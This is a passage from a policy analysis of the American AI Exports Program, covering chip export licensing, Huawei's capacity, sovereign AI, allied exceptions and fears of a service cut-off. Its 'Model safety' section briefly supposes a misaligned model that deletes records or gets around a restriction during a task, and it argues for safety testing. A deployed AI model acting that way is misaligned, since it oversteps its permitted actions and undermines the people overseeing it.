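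The new restriction also applies in the Gulf. BIS placed it in the end-use part of its regulations, and under its July rule, being on the UAE list doesn't exempt a company from that part. G42 can therefore import chips without a license but would generally need one to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese AI developer.

BIS also introduced a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

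| Recipient of advanced chips | License needed? |
|---|---|
| UAE government agency | No |
| Microsoft or another listed American company in the UAE | No |
| G42 or Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| Any other company in the UAE | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes |
| American company in Malaysia | No, if it meets the reporting requirements |
| Any of the above, if it will supply significant computing power to a Chinese-headquartered company | Yes |

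The exemption gives American operators an advantage. A Malaysian firm that wants its own data center has to apply for a license, while Amazon could build one in Malaysia without a license if it files reports. For the Program, this makes faster license reviews more useful in five countries than before, and it makes packages easier to deliver when an American company owns the hardware than when the buyer does.

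The timing has drawn attention to Nvidia. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Dow Jones confirms that Huang resigned and was later reappointed, but doesn't give the reasons. The rule probably had other origins too. It is 132 pages long, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), and Morgan Lewis reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had told Congress in July that the administration was focusing on new rules.

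### Model safety

These conditions all concern who can reach the chips and the models, and none of the public terms covers what a model might do when an authorized user runs it. The model could help someone design a biological weapon, an example of what researchers call a dangerous capability. It could also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users didn't intend, perhaps by deleting records or getting around a restriction during a task.

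The Program's call for proposals also doesn't require tests for dangerous capabilities or misaligned behavior, so a package could meet its cybersecurity standards and still include a model that nobody had tested. However, the International Trade Administration lists "other risk-mitigation considerations" under national security in the call. Commerce could use that phrase to ask for test results, but applicants can't know whether it will.

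In the dispute over the Gulf deals, the officials in The Star's report wanted more detailed terms for the chip shipments, and the Middle East Institute raised the idea of publishing the security requirements, but neither step would require developers to test their models.

There is a reasonable case for a testing condition. The call describes the menu as one of "vetted" packages, and a foreign ministry with no AI specialists could easily take that to mean the American government has checked the models. Commerce is already reviewing each package, so asking for existing test results would add little work.

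The objections to the testing condition are mostly practical. Developers replace their models every few months, so a test done at designation could soon be out of date. If the review is slow, an exporter might lose a sale to a Chinese competitor that faces no such condition. It may also make more sense to test a model once, before its general release, than again for each export package. But these are arguments about how to design the condition. Commerce could ask anchor members to supply the developer's latest results and update them whenever the model changes.

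The call leaves on-demand consortia to separate notices or guidance. A testing condition would be easier to write for these consortia because Commerce would know the buyer and the model's purpose, and could ask for tests that fit that purpose. For example, a model that answers questions about crop prices needs less scrutiny than one that can act on a government's computer systems.

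## Foreign buyers, national control and competition with China

The case for the Program depends on countries staying with American chips, cloud services and models once they have built on them. Supporters expect switching costs to keep them there. That would bring American companies revenue, get the countries used to American technical standards and leave them little reason to consider buying from Huawei. If enough countries did this, American AI would become what the America First Policy Institute calls "the global default".

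### How far a first purchase binds the buyer

The Washington Examiner article makes the boldest claim, that a country's choice of vendor becomes "nearly impossible to reverse" once the infrastructure is in place. For chips that train new models, the evidence supports something close to this. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented compared with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. If engineers in China still want Nvidia chips after years of official pressure to buy domestic ones, engineers in a country such as Brazil are unlikely to switch away from Nvidia readily.

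Running a finished model is easier to move to other hardware than training one. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still train largely on Nvidia chips but use more domestic chips to run the finished models. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models. Most foreign government ministries will run models but never train a large one, so the Program's typical customer is probably less tied to Nvidia than an AI developer is.

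Buyers can replace models more easily than any other part of the AI stack, at least when the weights are public. A government that hosts an open-weight model on its own machines can switch to another without building a new data center, though it has to retest its applications and repeat any fine-tuning. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) reports that countries increasingly see such models as the most practical way to avoid dependence on one vendor. Because switching is easy, an American developer could win a customer back from DeepSeek about as easily as it lost one.

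Buyers can also mix suppliers. A data center full of Nvidia chips can run Alibaba's Qwen models. Commerce bars Chinese models from the packages, but a customer who owns the hardware can still install them unless the contract forbids it. The Program's second phase also allows partial purchases. These make commercial sense but weaken the strategic argument, because a sale of chips alone earns money for Nvidia without giving any American developer influence over the models that run on them.

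On standards, the Examiner article argues that a health ministry using American diagnostic tools adopts American rules on privacy, security and accountability by default, from vendors "answerable to U.S. law". Defaults do tend to persist, though the ministry's own national law still governs its patient records. But many foreign governments worry about a vendor's obligations to Washington. A purchase that is hard to reverse benefits the United States more but is also riskier for the buyer. CNAS warns that the administration confirms those fears when it talks of dominating and locking in markets.

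### What China can supply

China is far behind the United States in AI hardware. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against roughly 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's flagship Ascend 950 has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, and half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Somala and Bye therefore estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia that year. They expect Huawei to remain around four years behind through 2030.

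Huawei's main obstacles are manufacturing equipment and memory. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturing partner can't pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's can. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, is also scarce. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei plans to compensate by linking 8,192 chips into a single system, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, but distant chips in the larger system communicate more slowly.

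On these figures, China cannot offer its own version of the Gulf deals for now. To match G42's 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, Huawei would need roughly 245,000 Ascend chips, or about a sixth of its output for the year, based on the seven-to-one ratio for the closely related B300. Smaller customers would need much less of that output. Five percent of it would be 75,000 chips, enough for 25 customers who want 3,000 each. Total output is therefore a poor guide to whether China can compete for a modest government contract in Africa or Southeast Asia.

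Huawei would still have to divert those chips from Chinese buyers, whose demand it can't meet. The Straits Times reports that it recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60%, telling customers that components were short. The same article describes Huawei as leading a Beijing-backed campaign to export the Chinese technology stack, but doesn't say how much money the state has put into it. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee that China is pursuing AI at every layer from chips to applications. China's policy therefore resembles the American one, but China has a much smaller supply of hardware to support it.

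CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that if the United States allowed sales of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Chinese companies could then use American chips to build data centers abroad that compete with American ones.

Chinese models are already serious competition. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, notes that several recent Chinese open-weight models perform close to the frontier and have been widely adopted around the world. Foreign users like open-weight models because they can run them on their own machines, adapt them and deploy them cheaply. They can use a Chinese model without a Huawei data center or a Chinese loan. The Program's offer is therefore strongest in chips, where China has little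 to sell, and faces the most competition in models, where buyers can switch most easily.

China may make it easier for the United States to compete. It has announced draft export controls, and according to CNAS, it may be shifting away from its long support for open-weight models. A government that has already downloaded a Chinese model could keep running it but might not get the next version.

### India, Malaysia and the European Union

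Many governments that American officials hope to sell to want "sovereign AI", meaning control over the computing power, data or models their AI depends on. They disagree about how much control they need. CNAS quotes a British minister who wants enough "strategic leverage" to be sure of access to the technology. It also reports that delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration in February 2026 defining AI sovereignty as "complete independence" from foreign platforms.

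Kratsios gave the American answer that same month at the AI Impact Summit in India. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Real AI sovereignty means owning and using best-in-class technology." He urged governments to seek strategic autonomy and rapid adoption instead of full self-sufficiency. He said they could build on American products and keep sensitive data within their borders, and he presented the Program as a way to help independent partners do this.

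His argument has some force. A country that insists on making everything itself may wait years and end up with worse hospitals and schools than it could have had with foreign AI. Huawei's difficulties show how hard it is to build a chip industry, even with the support of a large state.

But Kratsios could only make India an offer in principle, because Commerce had not yet designated any packages, and no Indian purchase in the months after the summit could have come through the Program. Indian customers could already get part of what he described without it. CNAS notes that by April at least two American cloud companies were offering customers in India and several other countries services that hide their data even from the cloud provider. India is also not among the five countries that BIS added to its license requirements in November, so faster license reviews would probably help sales to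 India less than sales to Malaysia.

Malaysia shows the competition with Huawei more directly. The Straits Times lists Malaysia and Egypt among the foreign markets that Huawei is "exploring", which is well short of a sale. Any Malaysian buyer would have to compete with DeepSeek and other Chinese customers for scarce chips and pay the higher price.

The November U.S. chip rule favors Malaysian customers who rent computing power from American companies over those who want to own their chips and now need a license. Huawei has its best chance with customers who want to own chips, because buying American ones now takes longer. GPPi expects the Program to concentrate on large, contested markets such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. The November rule also covers Brazil and Indonesia, so Commerce will be promoting packages in some of the markets where BIS has just made them harder to deliver.

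The main worry in the European Union is dependence on the United States itself. GPPi finds that Europe has felt more urgency about digital sovereignty since Trump announced the Program. GPPi says Europe could support suppliers that are neither American nor Chinese, which would give it more freedom but cost more and leave it with weaker technology for now. Or it could buy the best American systems and accept deeper dependence on the United States.

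A European cloud company could keep data under European ownership, but it would still need advanced chips, and Europe has no maker that rivals Nvidia. GPPi accepts that Europe can't escape all its dependencies and wants it to decide which layers are worth the investment. Local ownership doesn't guarantee reliability either. In March 2021 a fire at a Strasbourg data center of the French cloud company OVH destroyed the data of thousands of customers, because the site had no backup elsewhere.

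European companies have so far shown interest in the Program mostly as suppliers. GPPi names Nokia, Ericsson, Schneider Electric, SAP and Siemens among those that responded with some enthusiasm to Commerce's request for comments. These companies could use a consortium to reach customers outside Europe. Their interest is weak evidence of whether European governments will buy the packages.

The EU and Germany also joined Pax Silica, the State Department's initiative to secure the AI supply chain, in June 2026. Combs (2026) reported on its expansion that month in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. Membership may make deliveries faster, though it doesn't commit anyone to buy American AI. According to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026), the State Department wants to spend up to $50 million on a system that verifies the origin of chips and other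 AI goods to speed them through partner countries' ports. The system will start with a pilot in Panama. GPPi contrasts Pax Silica's language of partnership with the Program's message, which it sums up as "buy American".

### The National Champion Enterprise exception

Commerce left some room for foreign suppliers. Normally an American company has to be the largest supplier of hardware and infrastructure, and the models have to pass the American ownership test. But under the call for proposals, the International Trade Administration can let a foreign company fill either role, or both, as a "National Champion Enterprise" in a group still led by an American anchor. Commerce grants the exception case by case, in "exceptional" circumstances, and only for a package aimed at the company's home country. The proposal must explain why including the company would advance the American national interest.

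GPPi gives the example of a package for France in which Mistral, the French AI developer, could supply the models while American companies supplied the hardware. The table shows how the rules apply to this and some other cases, assuming that no company from a country of concern is involved.

| Foreign company's role | Can Commerce accept it? |
|---|---|
| Mistral supplies a closed model for France | Yes, with the exception |
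| Mistral supplies a closed model for Kenya | No |
| Mistral supplies an open-weight model for Kenya, and an American company deploys and supports it | Yes, without the exception |
| A British cloud company is the largest infrastructure supplier for the United Kingdom | Yes, with the exception |
| The same company is the largest infrastructure supplier for India | No |
| A German company leads the cybersecurity layer in any market | Yes, without the exception |

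The home-country limit reduces what allies can contribute. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, had asked Commerce to welcome allied companies more broadly in its *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025). It suggested that the United States and France jointly promote open-weight models from Nvidia and Mistral in contested markets to counter China's open models. The final rules still permit this because open-weight models have their own route, but they don't let Mistral export its closed models to a third country through the Program, even where the alternative is Chinese.

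The exception brings a country with a strong AI company closer to sovereign AI. The company keeps its place in the home market, gains experience with large deployments and gives its government a supplier subject to that country's law. But the American government decides whether to grant the exception, based on American interests. GPPi also worries that the Program could tie national champions more closely into supply chains that American companies dominate.

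Most countries have no company that could fill either role, so the exception doesn't help them. They may benefit more from local partners in the service layers. CNAS cites Honduras, which launched what it calls a sovereign AI platform in November 2025. MeetKai, a California company, deployed the infrastructure through Hondutel, the state telephone company. Hondutel gave MeetKai relationships with officials and regulators that it couldn't have built alone. CNAS wants Commerce to favor proposals with credible local partners when it decides on financial support. Under the call, applicants may describe such partners but don't have to. The Honduran launch came five months before Commerce accepted its first application, so MeetKai evidently didn't need the Program to make the sale.

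### Access to data and the power to cut off service

The exception doesn't settle the recurring worries that American authorities might access foreign data through the American companies that store it, and that Washington might order those companies to stop serving a country.

Confidential computing lets a government train and query models on sensitive records without revealing them to the cloud company. An American court could still order the company to hand over the records, but the company would not have them in readable form. The Institute for Progress recommends confidential computing and data centers inside the buyer's country wherever sovereignty is a concern. Confidential computing costs more than ordinary cloud service. CNAS suggests that financing through the Program could cover part of the difference for health, finance and defense, though the Program has no money of its own to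 lend.

CNAS thinks some systems should be able to run outside the buyer's borders. When Iran struck Amazon's data centers in the UAE, the country's data residency rules limited the company's ability to shift work abroad, and banking and payments suffered severe outages. CNAS concludes that sovereignty should mean keeping services running in a crisis, wherever the machines are. This is good advice for dealing with physical damage to data centers, but it is less reassuring to a government that fears Washington could cut off its service, since a backup with the same American company in another country could stop working on the same day.

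In April 2026 CNAS conceded that fears of an American "kill switch" might be overblown. Two months later the Trump administration imposed export controls on Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, after disagreeing with the company over whether deploying it was safe. Anthropic withdrew the model completely, according to 凤凰网科技's *美国AI战略的悖论* (2026), a Chinese account of an Axios report. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the abrupt ban on foreign use showed that policymakers no longer valued the strategy behind the Program. Another person in the industry predicted that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American products. The administration later lifted the controls.

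The government may have had a good safety reason, and it should be able to stop the export of a model it considers dangerous. But a hospital abroad that depends on the model loses service whatever the reason. The episode makes Kratsios's definition of sovereignty harder to accept, because a country doesn't really own the best technology if its supplier's government can withdraw it within days. The Program's rules don't address such withdrawals, so buyers of a designated package have no promise that service will last.

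American open-weight models would address much of this concern, since nobody in Washington can switch off a copy running on a foreign government's own machines. CNAS wants Commerce to include them in the program after rigorous tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers earn less from these models and have less control over misuse. A government that chooses them usually gives up some performance and would still need new chips every few years, which American export licensing could again block.
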